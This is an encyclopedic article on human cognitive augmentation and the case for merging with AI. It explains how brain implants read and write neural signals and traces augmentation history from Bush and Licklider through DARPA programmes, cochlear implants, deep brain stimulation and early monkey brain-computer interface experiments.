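# Human cognitive augmentation and the argument for merging with AI, with its medical and military drivers

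## What augmentation and merger mean, and how a brain implant works

Cognitive augmentation means using a tool, a device or a change to the body to improve what a person can perceive, remember, work out or do. Examples range from a notebook to an array of electrodes in the brain. Engineers, physicians and military planners have pursued augmentation since the 1940s, mostly to handle more information, treat paralysis or blindness, and train soldiers. A newer reason is the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will overtake people. The merger argument is that humans should join with AI to keep pace with it, control it or survive it. Its best-known supporter is Elon Musk, the entrepreneur who co-founded the implant company Neuralink. Supporters seldom define "merger", and the argument depends heavily on what present devices can do to a brain.

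### Tools, wearable sensors and implants

An external tool, such as writing, a pocket calculator or a chatbot, leaves the nervous system as it is. Information reaches the user through the eyes and ears and leaves through the hands and voice. A non-invasive device measures or influences the brain from outside the skull. The most common example is electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up voltages through electrodes on the scalp. An implant sits inside the body, where a surgeon or other specialist has to place it.

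A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands, stimulates the brain to deliver information, or does both. Recording neural activity is called reading, and stimulating neurons to change their activity is called writing. *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration* (Muirhead, Layard Horsfall and colleagues, 2024) avoids the term BCI because the literature defines it inconsistently.

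The choice between scalp and implant trades safety against detail. A scalp electrode registers the average activity of a great many neurons, weakened by bone and skin, which limits both the precision of the signal and the rate at which a user can send commands, according to *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* (2023). Implants get closer, by degrees. Muirhead and colleagues list four places where clinical trials have put recording electrodes:

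- inside the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where an electrode can pick up single neurons;
- on the surface of the brain, under the dura, the tough membrane that encloses it;
- on top of the dura, which lowers the risk of injury and infection but blurs the signal;
- inside a large vein, on a stent, which spares the patient an opening in the skull but also records through a layer of tissue.

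A channel is an independent point at which a device records or stimulates. The most widely used intracortical device, the Utah array, is a 4-millimetre square that typically carries 100 silicon needles, each 1.5 millimetres long. Neuralink's first human implant had 64 flexible threads with 16 electrodes each, or 1,024 channels. Some threads later slipped out of the brain, so an implant can end up with fewer working channels than it had at surgery.

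Therapy restores a lost or impaired function, and enhancement takes a healthy person beyond their normal level. The same device can do either, depending on who uses it. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a paralysed man who could type about 6 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and averaged 56 with a speech implant. For him that is a large therapeutic gain. A healthy adult who already talks faster than that would gain very little from the same device. Clinical studies of cortical implants have mainly enrolled people with impaired sight, speech or movement, so any forecast about healthy users extrapolates from patients.

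### From a neuron to a cursor

The man with the speech implant, whom the researchers call T15, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023 surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that governs speech. When he tries to move, neurons there fire brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and nearby electrodes pick up the changes in voltage. The equipment samples all 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. Software then keeps the frequencies between 250 and 5,000 hertz, where the spikes show up, and subtracts noise that many electrodes share.

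The system then reduces each channel to two numbers, called features. The first is the number of times the voltage dipped past a threshold of 4.5 times the channel's root-mean-square level, which gives a rough count of nearby spikes. The second is the power of the filtered signal. The 256 channels produce 512 features, which the system updates every 10 milliseconds when T15 is moving a cursor.

A decoder is the trained software that maps such numbers to an intended movement, letter or word. It can work because many neurons are tuned, meaning they fire faster for some intended movements than for others. Muirhead and colleagues recount that in the first person to receive a Utah array, one recorded unit fired faster on the cue to move a cursor up and another on the cue to move it down. The simplest decoder uses weighted sums of the features. In outline, *v* = *Wf*, where *f* is the list of 512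 features, *v* is the cursor's velocity (one number for left and right, one for up and down) and *W* is a table of 2 × 512 weights. Training the decoder means finding these weights. For example, a channel that becomes more active when the user wants to move the cursor up gets a positive weight for upward motion.

T15 cannot make the movements, so the training has to rely on his attempts to make them. Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, showed him a ring of eight targets with a ninth in the centre. When a target turned green, he tried to move as if steering the cursor to it, for instance with his right hand on a mouse. At first the computer did all the steering. Every two or three seconds, software refitted the decoder to the data so far and compared the direction it predicted with the true direction to the target. Guessing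 would give an average error of 90 degrees. Once the error fell below 80 degrees, the computer began to reduce its help, and at 60 degrees T15 had full control. He reached his first target 40 seconds into his first time using an implant to control a cursor.

A user can control the cursor despite an average error of 60 degrees, because the decoder issues a new velocity a hundred times a second and the user can correct the cursor when it drifts. A second decoder handles clicks, which T15 makes by trying to close his hand.

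Decoding speech from the same electrodes takes more steps. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the latest features to estimate the probability of each of the 39 phonemes of American English. A language model then searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the most likely sentence.

Decoders also become less accurate over time because the array shifts slightly, the surrounding tissue changes, and the neurons change what they respond to. A neuron that fired for leftward movement one week may show no such preference the next. Early users had to retrain the decoder before every session. T15's speech decoder keeps adjusting in the background as he talks.

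Engineers often measure performance by bit rate, the amount of information a person or device transmits per second. To test cursor control, they light up one square in a grid and ask the user to select it. A correct choice counts for more when the grid has more squares. On a grid of 196 squares, T15 managed about 2.9 bits per second with the implant and 0.8 with an eye tracker. On a coarser grid of 36 squares, Card and colleagues found the order reversed for the same man and implant, with 1.7 for the implant and 2.6 for the eye tracker. Bit rates are comparable only when researchers define and measure them in the same way, which matters for the later dispute over human bandwidth.

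### Why writing is harder than reading

An implant can read brain activity that researchers only partly understand. Its decoder needs a dependable statistical link between neural firing and something researchers can name, such as the direction of a target, and the user can see the decoder's mistakes and correct them. Writing to the brain requires knowing which pattern of activity would carry the message, and then producing that pattern in the right cells.

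Stimulating neurons with electric current is imprecise. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* (2023) cites an early estimate that one pulse of 40 microamperes directly excites cell bodies up to 400 micrometres away. The pulse also excites passing nerve fibres, which carry the effect further. In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023) stimulated single channels in three macaques and recorded spikes from neurons throughout the array within 12 milliseconds, usually followed by inhibition lasting up to 150 milliseconds. Histed and colleagues, whose work *Local Neuronal Responses to Intracortical Microstimulation in Rats' Barrel Cortex* (2022) summarises, found that the affected cells were thinly scattered rather than clustered in a ball around the electrode, and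 that moving the tip by some tens of micrometres dramatically changed which cells were affected.

In *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, Fine and Boynton (2024) argue that smaller and more numerous electrodes would improve artificial vision much less than people expect. A neuron in the primary visual cortex responds to a patch of the visual field, not to a point, so even a very precise electrode evokes a patch of light. They built a computer model on that principle and checked it against decades of reports from people who had received cortical stimulation. Its predictions of brightness and size correlated with those reports at roughly 0.8. When they simulated finer devices, shrinking the radius of stimulated tissue below half a millimetre brought little gain in sharpness, and of three electrode layouts, the one with the fewest electrodes gave the most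 intelligible picture. In another simulation, which the University of Washington describes in *UW model shows cortical implants like Elon Musk's Blindsight unlikely to exceed normal human vision* (2024), an image of a cat that is clear at 45,000 pixels is blurred when produced by 45,000 electrodes.

This model covers one visual area and leaves out complex interactions between neurons. A device that reproduced the natural pattern of firing might do better. But a single star in the night sky sets off hundreds of neurons with different receptive fields, as Discover Magazine explains in *Brain Implants Like Neuralink's Blindsight Help Restore Sight, But Face Pixel Problems*. An implant would have to imitate that whole pattern to make a person see the star.

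Vision is a favourable case because neuroscientists have mapped how the visual cortex represents space, but nobody has a comparable map for beliefs or skills. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book that calls for a halt to AI research and development, argues that a computer screen already delivers information to the brain at a good rate. To improve on a screen, an implant would have to connect new information with the thoughts, beliefs and skills a person already has, and scientists are far from decoding how the brain encodes them.

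*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory rests mainly on which neurons connect and how strongly, but there was no clear consensus on which physical features, or what scale of detail, one would have to measure to recover a memory. Fewer than one in twelve of those invited replied, so the percentages are uncertain, but the disagreement still suggests that neuroscientists have not worked out how the brain encodes memories.

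Writing information into the brain can be useful even when it is crude. *Brain Computer Interface Advances Help Reconnect the Mind and Body*, in The Scientist, describes Keith Thomas, who was left paralysed from the chest down and without feeling in his hands by a diving accident in 2020. His implants both read his brain activity and stimulate it. He has regained some sensation and can pick up an empty eggshell without breaking it, though a touch on the hand is much simpler to convey than a fact or an opinion.

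### Three meanings of merger

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous essayist niplav reports looking for a clear public account of how people would merge with AI systems and not finding one. niplav disclaims expertise in both neuroscience and AI, but the complaint is fair, because "merge" can mean at least three different things.

The mildest form of merger is faster interaction with a separate AI. Suppose that T15, who already uses his implant as a keyboard and mouse, asks a chatbot a question. The link between them is new, but they remain two systems, and each would keep working if someone cut the link. niplav observes that a person with an ordinary keyboard could probably do everything such a user does, only more slowly.

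In shared processing, brain and machine each do part of the same piece of thinking, and neither part is complete alone. niplav sketches an AI system in which a group of people with implants does the long-term planning and software does the short-term planning. No such system exists. T15's speech decoder slightly resembles one, because his neurons provide evidence about sounds and a language model chooses the words. The results can be fluent but wrong. One decoded sentence, which T15 rated only "mostly correct", described someone creating a video game for killer whales. He remains the author of what he says because he checks the text and can correct it. This safeguard would be harder to keep if the shared work were a plan or a judgement.

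Gradual replacement is the most complete form of merger. A surgeon would remove a small patch of brain tissue and put in a circuit that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, then repeat this with the next patch until no living brain tissue was left. Present implants offer little precedent. Doctors call them prostheses because they bypass a broken pathway, such as the one from motor cortex to muscle, while the tissue that forms the intention stays in place. A replacement circuit would have to read and write in the brain's own code at every connection it took over. The closest idea with expert forecasts is whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median guess for a human emulation was about 2125. That date is only a loose guide to gradual replacement, because an emulation need not replace the brain piece by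 piece.

Evidence for one kind of merger does not carry over to the others. T15's results show that a fast link can work, but not that anyone could share a train of thought with a machine or survive the replacement of their brain.

### The merger argument as five claims

Set out in full, the merger argument makes five claims, each open to its own test:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans.
2. Unaided humans will then lose their influence over what happens.
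3. Augmentation can raise human ability enough to matter.
4. Medical and military demand will pay for the technology.
5. The merged beings will keep control of AI, and they will still be us.

The conclusion needs all five claims, so someone who gives each an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about 33%. People also disagree with the argument at different points. *If Anyone Builds It* assumes that AI can surpass humans and denies that augmented humans could keep up, but still favours augmentation in the hope that cleverer people might find another way out. A hospital executive might accept the fourth claim without considering the rest, though money for treating paralysis may never produce a device that a healthy person would want.

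The fifth claim combines two questions that have to be answered separately. The first is whether we would keep control, which depends partly on alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The second is whether the merged beings would still be us, which is a question of personal identity.

The third claim depends on what "enough to matter" means. Augmentation could transform a society without producing a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains. Writing and computers improved the quality and speed of human thought without making anyone superintelligent. An implant that let every engineer work twice as fast would change the economy within a few years, but those engineers might still fall far behind an advanced AI. Evidence that a device makes people more capable therefore supports the modest form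 of the third claim, but the merger argument requires a gain large enough to preserve human influence alongside AI systems that are themselves improving.

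## Early plans to amplify human intellect with machines, 1945–1979

Between 1945 and the late 1970s, a small number of engineers and scientists, mostly in the United States, worked out the main ideas behind cognitive augmentation. Most wanted better external tools, but they disagreed about how long people would remain useful partners for computers. The US military did not begin funding work on a direct link between a computer and the brain until the 1970s.

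### Bush's desk and Ashby's amplifier

Vannevar Bush coordinated about six thousand American scientists who were applying their work to warfare during the Second World War. In July 1945, he proposed in *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945) that their peacetime task be to make the store of human knowledge easier to use. He wrote that knowledge was growing at a prodigious rate, while people still searched it with methods from the age of square-rigged ships.

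Bush's remedy was the memex, an imaginary desk in which a person would keep books, records and letters on microfilm and call them up on a screen. He described it as "an enlarged intimate supplement to his memory". A user viewing two documents could press a key to link them, so that either one would later bring up the other. A series of such links made a trail. In Bush's example, someone studying the Turkish bow builds a trail through histories and encyclopaedia articles, adds notes on the elasticity of materials, and years later copies the whole trail for a friend.

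Bush described the memex in a magazine article, but it had no sponsor or contract and nobody built it. Near the end of the article, he also raised the possibility of a more direct link between brain and machine. Electrodes on the scalp could already record traces of the brain's electrical activity, and he wondered whether information would always have to be converted into sound or movement to pass from one electrical system to another.

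W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who directed research at a private mental hospital, published *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* in 1956. He treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many candidates. A person who cannot find the answer may still be able to specify a test that it must pass. A machine can then run through the candidates and stop at one that passes, so it can do far more selecting than the person who built it.

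A problem with 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million candidate solutions. A person who checks one a minute would need nearly two years to check them all, and a machine that checks a thousand a second would need about 17 minutes. With 60 choices, the same machine would need more than 30 million years, so an intelligence amplifier needs a better method than checking every candidate. Its answer also depends on the test that a person specifies for recognizing a solution, and if that test is wrong, the answer will be too.

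### Licklider's record of his own thinking

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted to know which parts of thinking a computer could take over. In the spring and summer of 1957, he kept a record of what he did during his working hours. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think: searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. He once spent several hours converting figures from six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, because no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. Once he could compare the figures, he saw the answer within seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose problems according to how much clerical work they required.

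Licklider was his own only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. His figure still allows a rough calculation, which he did not make himself. If a computer does the preparatory 85% of the work *s* times faster and the other 15% takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.15 + 0.85/*s*).

A computer that does the preparation ten times faster makes the whole job about 4.3 times faster. Even an infinitely fast computer could not make the job more than 6.7 times faster, because the person would still need time to think. The calculation leaves out improvements in the quality of the thinking, which Licklider also expected.

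In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare events that no programmer had foreseen. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, draw the graphs and answer questions. It could also suggest a course of action or recognise a pattern, but Licklider gave it a "clearly secondary status" in such work. He divided the work this way because he saw people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" that adapt readily to new information, and computers as fast and accurate but tied to their programs.

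For Licklider, symbiosis required a computer that helped people formulate a problem as well as solve it. He excluded tools that merely extended the user's arm or eye, and control centres where operators did whatever engineers had failed to automate. Computers of the time could not help formulate problems, partly because users had to plan every step in advance. In his example, a commander formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives 20 feet of paper covered in numbers, after the battle is over.

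Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, because he thought machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered their own province. He was content to concede the distant future to them. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He accepted the first claim of the merger argument, that AI will surpass unaided humans, but did not offer symbiosis as a lasting defence. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years" and did not discuss who would set them later.

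The military had the most urgent use for such a partnership. Licklider thought that a company president could usually wait for a briefing, whereas a commander might have ten minutes to make a critical decision. In 1962 he was hired to run computing research at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US government had created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The Pentagon wanted better command and control of its forces. Licklider used much of his budget to develop time-sharing, which lets many people use one expensive computer at once. His paper had listed time-sharing among the requirements for symbiosis.

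### Engelbart's system of person, tools and training

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, had been thinking along similar lines since 1951. In his 1962 *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, he wrote that he had met "almost nothing but negative reactions" for years. By then he had spent two years on the groundwork. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research provided modest funding and SRI added some of its own. In return, Engelbart gave the Air Force *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), which set out a theory and a research plan.

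By augmenting the intellect, Engelbart meant making a person better able to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He doubted that native intelligence was what held most people back. A person with a normal brain but no modern education could not request a book from a library or drive through traffic, because those abilities also depend on things that a culture supplies. Engelbart sorted them into four classes:

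- artefacts, the physical objects with which people handle materials and symbols;
- language, the concepts and symbols with which people describe the world to themselves;
- methodology, the procedures and strategies with which they organise their work;
- training, the practice that makes them competent with the other three.

He treated the person and these four aids as one system, because a change in one part alters what the others can do. He imagined a typewriter with a pencil-like reader that could copy any line of earlier typing. Besides saving retyping, it would let a writer put down first thoughts in any order, rearrange them afterwards, and so handle a more complicated argument. Those new habits would then create a use for further tools. An employer who bought the machine without changing people's methods and training would get only part of the benefit.

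Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" because he did not propose to make anyone's brain more capable. He later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system, and his promises should be read in that sense. In an example from his report, an architect designs a building on a computer screen, and the computer warns that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect designs better with the computer but would lose that advantage without it.

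He also had a plan for speeding up the research. A group of four to six programmers would build tools to help with their own programming, then use those tools to build better ones. Programming suited the plan because it was demanding and its results were easy to check, since a program either runs correctly or does not. If no improvement was obvious after a year or so, the group would turn to more careful scientific methods.

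The gains from this feedback loop can compound. If every round of improvement made the team 20% faster, five rounds would make it about 2.5 times as fast. Engelbart gave no such rate, and the example assumes that later improvements are as large and as easy to find as the first ones. He suggested that gains in intellectual effectiveness might match the gains in personal travel since horses and sailing boats.

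ARPA and NASA later joined the Air Force in funding Engelbart's laboratory. ARPA was supporting interactive computing in general, while NASA wanted better ways to work with displays. NASA funded a comparison of pointing devices, in which practised users did best with the mouse, the laboratory's invention. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, Irby also credits Engelbart with the first two-dimensional editing system and the first demonstrations of shared screens and of text mixed with graphics.

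In December 1968 Engelbart showed the results to a computing conference in San Francisco in a 90-minute live demonstration. He edited text on a screen, followed links between documents, and worked on a shared display with colleagues at the laboratory some 30 miles away. With his left hand he used a keyset, a row of five keys pressed in combinations, like piano chords. The keyset never became as popular as the mouse, as *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* notes. A newcomer can use a mouse within minutes but has to learn the chords. Most people apparently preferred the tool that required less training, although Engelbart had counted training as part of the system.

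The laboratory's programmers used the system to develop it further, so the feedback loop did operate. The demonstration proved that the tools worked, but it could not measure how much faster or better people thought with them, or whether each round of improvement shortened the next.

### Good's explosion, without the person

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough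 to tell them how to keep it under control. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a critical blog post, reprints the passage.

Engelbart's researchers also used their inventions to produce further inventions, but before each new round, people had to understand the new tools, learn to use them and decide what to do next. If 15% of the job always proceeds at human speed, as in the calculation from Licklider's working hours, even the best computer can't make the whole job more than 6.7 times faster. Good's machine doesn't have this limit because it does the whole job itself.

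Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow goes too far. Each successor to the machine might be a smaller improvement than the last, if the design problems get harder faster than the designers get cleverer. Experiments and manufacturing also take time. Good's premise supports the conclusion that an ultraintelligent machine could improve on itself, but the speed and size of the explosion depend on how difficult each improvement is.

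In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good declared that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought that its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, so he gave much of the paper to a theory of how groups of neurons represent meaning. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. This forecast, which Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity* (1993), was wrong about the date.

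Good's paper grew out of conference talks in 1962 and 1963. He gave his affiliations as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, a British public research centre. He also thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon. These connections do not establish that anyone had commissioned his speculations, and he attached no programme of work to them. Engelbart had promised the Air Force more effective problem-solvers, a goal that was much easier to ask a sponsor to fund.

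### The cyborg as a plan for space travel

Manfred Clynes, an engineer, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, coined the word "cyborg" for a person whose body is adapted to space. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) argued that astronauts should make such adaptations instead of carrying an earthly environment with them. They compared a traveller who relied on a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water along when it goes to live on land. The word now suggests a person with mechanical limbs or a computer in the head.

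Clynes and Kline used "cyborg" to mean a person with added devices that extend the body's unconscious self-regulation, such as its control of temperature and blood pressure. They wanted to adjust these controls for conditions in space. In one of their examples, a sensor measures blood pressure, a controller compares the reading with a target, and a pump releases a drug in an amount that depends on the difference. The astronaut would not have to think about the process and would be free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

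Clynes and Kline could point to an existing pump, a capsule 7 centimetres long that experimenters had implanted under the skin of rats. Existing models could release as little as a hundredth of a millilitre of a drug per day for 200 days. The pump still lacked a sensor and controller, and nobody knew what the right blood pressure in space would be. Their other proposals went far beyond the evidence. They suggested replacing the lungs with a device that would recover oxygen from carbon dioxide, cooling astronauts on long voyages to reduce their need for food, and using drugs to keep them awake for weeks on shorter ones. They also wanted ground control or a crewmate to be able to trigger the release of antipsychotic medication in an astronaut who had lost touch with reality and refused treatment.

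The devices were meant to save an astronaut's attention by taking over bodily chores, much as Licklider's computer would take over clerical ones. None of this would have made the astronaut more intelligent. *Cyborgs and Space* names no sponsor for the proposal, though it draws on Air Force experiments with drugs that protected monkeys from radiation. NASA had an interest in keeping crews alive on long flights, and the online history *1960 – Cyborg* lists a later *Cyborg Study* by Driscoll for the agency.

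### Vidal and the first military brain-interface programme

Jacques Vidal, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), took up the question Bush had raised. In his 1973 paper *Toward Direct Brain-Computer Communication*, he proposed that electrical signals from the brain could carry information to a computer or control "prosthetic devices or spaceships". The paper is quoted in Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a history of the agency's brain research by Niko McCarty and Milan Cvitkovic. The National Science Foundation, the US agency for basic research, supported Vidal's early work, and a military contract followed.

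Vidal recorded brain activity from the scalp with EEG. When a person sees a flash, the visual cortex produces a characteristic electrical response, but other brain activity largely hides it. Researchers usually averaged many recordings to make the response visible. This reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of recordings, so averaging over a hundred flashes makes the response ten times clearer. Someone trying to control a computer cannot wait for a hundred flashes, so Vidal had to recognise the response to a single one.

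By 1977 Jacques Vidal could detect brain signals well enough for people to use them to steer an object through a maze on a screen. The user looked at one of four points around a flashing pattern, and the response over the visual cortex differed depending on the point. The computer classified the response and moved the object in the corresponding direction. The brain signal controlled the object in real time, but the user had to move their eyes to choose a direction. Each choice among four directions carried at most two bits of information, and a joystick would have done the same job more easily.

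ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA. In 1974, the year after Vidal's paper, it opened a Cybernetics Technology Division and launched its first neurotechnology programme, Close-Coupled Man/Machine Systems Research, also known as Biocybernetics. Codon describes the programme's aim as building "new communication links between man and computer-assisted systems" and suggests that Vidal's paper persuaded the agency. The sequence of dates fits that account but does not prove it. DARPA funded teams at UCLA, Harvard, Stanford, MIT, the universities of Rochester and Illinois, a naval health research centre and a company in Virginia.

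One result was a "silent, fast typewriter" that the user controlled through electrodes, which picked up signals from muscles rather than the brain. At Illinois, Emanuel Donchin's group studied a brain wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after an unexpected event. The wave that followed an occasional tone shrank when the person was busy with another demanding task, so it could be used to measure mental workload. An aircraft designer might use it to find out when a pilot had too much to do. The method let a computer detect something about the user's state but did not let the user give commands.

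After the programme ended, DARPA's interest in neurotechnology faded, and the agency did not return to the field until 1999, about two decades later. McCarty and Cvitkovic do not explain why, but the results suggest one reason. Signals from the scalp allowed only a few slow commands, and a healthy operator could already do better with a keyboard or joystick.

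## Restoring lost function: medicine and defence build the first implants, 1961–2008

People who were deaf or paralysed had much more to gain from a crude device than healthy operators did, so electronics were first implanted in the nervous system as treatment. By 2008, well over 100,000 people had an implant that stimulated the inner ear or the brain, but only a handful had one that read their intended movements from the cortex.

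### Hearing through a few electrodes

In most people with profound deafness, the hair cells that turn vibration into nerve signals are missing or damaged, but much of the auditory nerve survives. A cochlear implant bypasses the hair cells and stimulates the nerve with electric current. William House, an ear surgeon in Los Angeles, implanted his first patients in 1961. He soon had to remove the devices because the patients' bodies reacted badly to the materials.

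In a modern implant, a microphone picks up sound and a processor splits it into frequency bands. The processor tracks changes in loudness in each band and discards the finer detail. It sends the result through the skin by radio to a receiver, which delivers pulses to a row of electrodes (22 in one common design) inside the cochlea, the spiral chamber of the inner ear. High pitches normally excite the nerve near the entrance to the spiral and low pitches excite it further in, so the receiver sends each band to the electrode at the matching place.

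Speech can still be understood after this crude treatment. In *Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues* (1995), Shannon and colleagues replaced recorded speech with a few bands of noise that rose and fell in loudness as the original had. Listeners with normal hearing needed only three or four bands to understand most of it in a quiet room. Implant users find it much harder to follow music, or conversation in a noisy restaurant, because both depend more on the fine detail of pitch.

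The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved House's single-electrode implant for adults in 1984. It approved a 22-electrode model in 1985 and extended approval to children aged two and over in 1990. The US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders put the number of registered devices worldwide at about 737,000 in 2019, and the hearing researcher Fan-Gang Zeng estimated in 2022 that the total had passed a million. There are fewer users than devices because some people have an implant in each ear.

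The cochlear implant shows that writing to the nervous system can work with very few channels. Engineers knew which place in the cochlea stood for which pitch, and the rest of the hearing pathway could interpret the signal. A device for writing facts or skills would lack both advantages. The implant is purely a therapy. Its users hear less well than people with normal hearing, and the surgery can destroy any remaining natural hearing in the implanted ear.

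### Stimulating deep structures to control movement

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) uses electrodes implanted in the brain. Surgeons used to treat severe tremor by destroying a small part of the thalamus, a relay station near the centre of the brain. They first stimulated the spot to check that it was the right one. In 1987 the French neurosurgeon Alim-Louis Benabid found that rapid stimulation could suppress the tremor without destroying tissue. In the system that followed, a thin lead, typically with four contacts, runs from the target to a pulse generator under the collarbone. The generator sends about 130 pulses a second, and a doctor can adjust or stop it.

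The pulses appear to disrupt abnormal patterns of brain activity, though neuroscientists still disagree about how. They do not carry instructions for movement. The FDA approved DBS for tremor in 1997 and for other symptoms of advanced Parkinson's disease in 2002. In 2003, under a special rule for rare conditions, it also approved DBS for dystonia, which causes involuntary muscle contractions.

In *A Randomized Trial of Deep-Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2006), Deuschl and colleagues assigned 156 patients with advanced disease to deep-brain stimulation (DBS) with medication or to medication alone. After six months, quality of life had improved by about a quarter in the DBS group and had hardly changed in the medication-only group. Serious adverse events affected 13% of the DBS group and 4% of the medication-only group, and one patient died of a brain haemorrhage after the operation.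 Surgeons also have to deal with infections, misplaced leads and batteries that run down.

A patient who can no longer hold a cup may reasonably accept those odds, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit, which no implant offered.

### One neuron and a food pellet

Reading from the brain began with animals. In *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (Fetz, 1969), the neuroscientist Eberhard Fetz placed an electrode next to a single neuron in an awake monkey's motor cortex and gave the monkey a food pellet whenever the neuron fired fast. The monkey could usually also hear or see feedback on the firing rate, such as a meter whose needle moved with the neuron's activity, a setup Fetz shows in his lecture slides. After several training sessions, monkeys could raise the firing rate of a newly found neuron by 50 to 500%.

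In 1973 Fetz and a colleague showed that monkeys could control neighbouring neurons independently. This answered the objection that the animals had only learned to become excited, which would raise the activity of many neurons at once. The early experiments needed almost no decoding, because the animal learned to produce whatever signal the equipment rewarded. Letting a person move a cursor in any direction requires recording from many neurons and combining their signals with a decoder, and researchers spent the next three decades developing electrodes and computers that could do this.

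### Monkeys with cursors and robot arms, 2002–2004

John Donoghue's group at Brown University wanted a decoder that worked without weeks of training. In *Instant neural control of a movement signal* (Serruya and colleagues, 2002), they decoded the activity of 7 to 30 neurons using a 100-electrode array in the motor cortex. Three monkeys first moved a cursor with a handle while the software learned how the neurons' firing related to position. The researchers then disconnected the handle and let the neural signal move the cursor. A monkey could immediately steer it to any point in a square equivalent to one about 14 centimetres wide viewed from 57 centimetres away.

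Brown University's *Researchers demonstrate direct, real-time brain control of cursor* (2002) adds that the animals kept this up for an average of about two minutes at a time and corrected a straying cursor nearly as fast as they did by hand. They also kept moving their hands as if the handle still worked. A paralysed person could not do that, so the experiment left open whether the signal would persist without movement.

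Miguel Nicolelis's group at Duke University investigated that question with a harder task. For *Learning to Control a Brain–Machine Interface for Reaching and Grasping by Primates* (2003), Carmena, Lebedev and colleagues implanted 96 fine wires in one macaque and 320 in another, across several areas of the cortex. The monkeys moved a cursor to a target, then gripped with the right force to grasp a virtual object. They had five seconds to reach each target and earn juice. After collecting about 30 minutes of data while the monkeys used a hand-held pole, the researchers fixed the decoder's settings and switched control from the pole to the decoder.

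The decoder extended the weighted sum described earlier by adding a short history:

*y*(*t*) = *b* + Σ *a*(*u*) *x*(*t* − *u*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the hand's velocity or another quantity at time *t*, *x* is the list of firing rates, *a*(*u*) gives the weights for activity *u* steps earlier, and *b* is a constant. The sum covers ten steps of a tenth of a second each, so with 100 neurons each prediction uses 1,000 firing rates.

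At their best, these models accounted for 85% of the variance in hand position, 80% in velocity and 95% in gripping force. These figures measure how well the software predicted the monkeys' movements with the pole, not how often brain control succeeded. Even at 85%, the typical error was nearly two-fifths of the hand's usual spread around its average position. The monkeys could compensate because they saw the cursor, and with training they succeeded nearly as often under brain control as with the pole.

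Both monkeys eventually stopped moving their arms. When the researchers took the pole away, the monkeys' arm muscles showed almost no activity, but the cursor still moved. The group also added a real robot arm to the control loop, and the arm responded 60 to 90 milliseconds late. Performance dropped and took about seven sessions to recover. Carmena and colleagues concluded that a cursor alone was too easy a test for a device meant to move a limb.

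The two groups disagreed about how many neurons an implant needs. Donoghue had shown that a few were enough to control a cursor. Nicolelis's team replied that reaching and grasping require far more, and that an implant relying on a few neurons would fail when it lost the signal from some of them. Both claims can be true because the tasks differed. Patients also need a device that works for years, while a laboratory demonstration can use whichever neurons are working that day.

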